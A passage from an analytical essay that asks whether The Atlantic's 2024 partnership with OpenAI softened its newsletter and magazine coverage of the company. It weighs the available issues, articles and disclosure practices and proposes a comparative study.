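A fair comparison would need several issues from both before and after the May 2024 deal. The interviews with Marcus and Birhane and the issue on the year ahead came before it, but no confirmed issue can be dated with certainty to the period after it. The closest candidate is Beres's piece on TikTok, which he could have written shortly before the deal or well after it.

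Even if the TikTok issue is a later one, it reveals little about what changed after the partnership. A single issue can't show how often the newsletter came out. Its best-known passage is an argument by Beres, whereas the December issues were mostly interviews, but the format already varied before OpenAI paid anything, since the issue on 2024 was built around Andersen's questions. In December 2023, Beres wrote that OpenAI had fallen into chaos, and he let Marcus attack the AI companies for their secrecy. In the TikTok passage he called generative AI largely speculative, a description unlikely to please a paying partner, though he was not writing about OpenAI in particular.

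Disclosure should be the easiest thing to check. The 2023 issues had no partnership to disclose, and the quoted part of the TikTok issue didn't call for disclosure. A useful check would need an issue from June 2024 or later that discusses OpenAI at length. Failing to mention the partnership there would be a real lapse, and a worse one than on the website, because a subscriber may read only the email. The material so far shows no sign that the newsletter went easier on OpenAI, but there is too little of it to rule that out.

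### The magazine's coverage of OpenAI

Much more is known about the magazine's ordinary articles, which stayed critical. A week before the deal, Warzel wrote that OpenAI acted as if its imagined superintelligence were too important for "prosaic concerns such as copyright and attribution", a passage Nieman Lab also highlighted. Wong's doubts about attribution appeared a month after the deal. In January 2025, after Altman joined President Trump at the White House to announce a vast data-centre project, the magazine ran *OpenAI Goes MAGA*. That May, after OpenAI dropped a plan to free its business from its nonprofit parent's control, Wong (2025) judged in *OpenAI Can Stop Pretending* that the company was good at getting what it wanted with or without a nonprofit mission. The headline of *The Great AI Lock-In Has Begun* is similarly critical, since "lock-in" is a business term for customers finding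 it too costly to leave.

*The Newspaper That Hired ChatGPT*, about the Italian daily Il Foglio's experiment with an AI-written edition, discloses the magazine's partnership with OpenAI. The partnership was plainly relevant to that article, but one example doesn't show that the magazine always disclosed it in such cases.

If the coverage had become gentler or harsher, the deal would be only one possible cause. OpenAI's leadership, legal structure and politics changed a great deal after May 2024, and reporters would have written about the company differently no matter who was paying their employer. The magazine's staff also changed when Beres took leave in 2026 and when Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, was hired as a contributing writer that September, according to *Tech columnist Roose joining The Atlantic* (Roush, 2026). The newsletter had another reason to change,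 since its editors had planned it to run for eight weeks and then had to fill it indefinitely.

The harsh articles are good evidence that OpenAI didn't buy favorable coverage. They can't rule out an influence on which stories editors choose, because there is no record of the stories that nobody assigns. An editor who knows that colleagues on the business side signed a nondisclosure agreement might hesitate over an investigation into what OpenAI pays publishers, and never put the reason into words. Writers might also be harder on OpenAI than on its rivals to show that nobody had bought them. Thompson doesn't know what the magazine will publish, but that is no safeguard, since the editors know who the partner is.

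A better test would compare the magazine's coverage of OpenAI with its coverage of Google and Anthropic over the same months, and then with the coverage in a magazine that has no AI deal. It would have to examine the choice of subjects as well as the tone. Nobody seems to have published such a study of The Atlantic.
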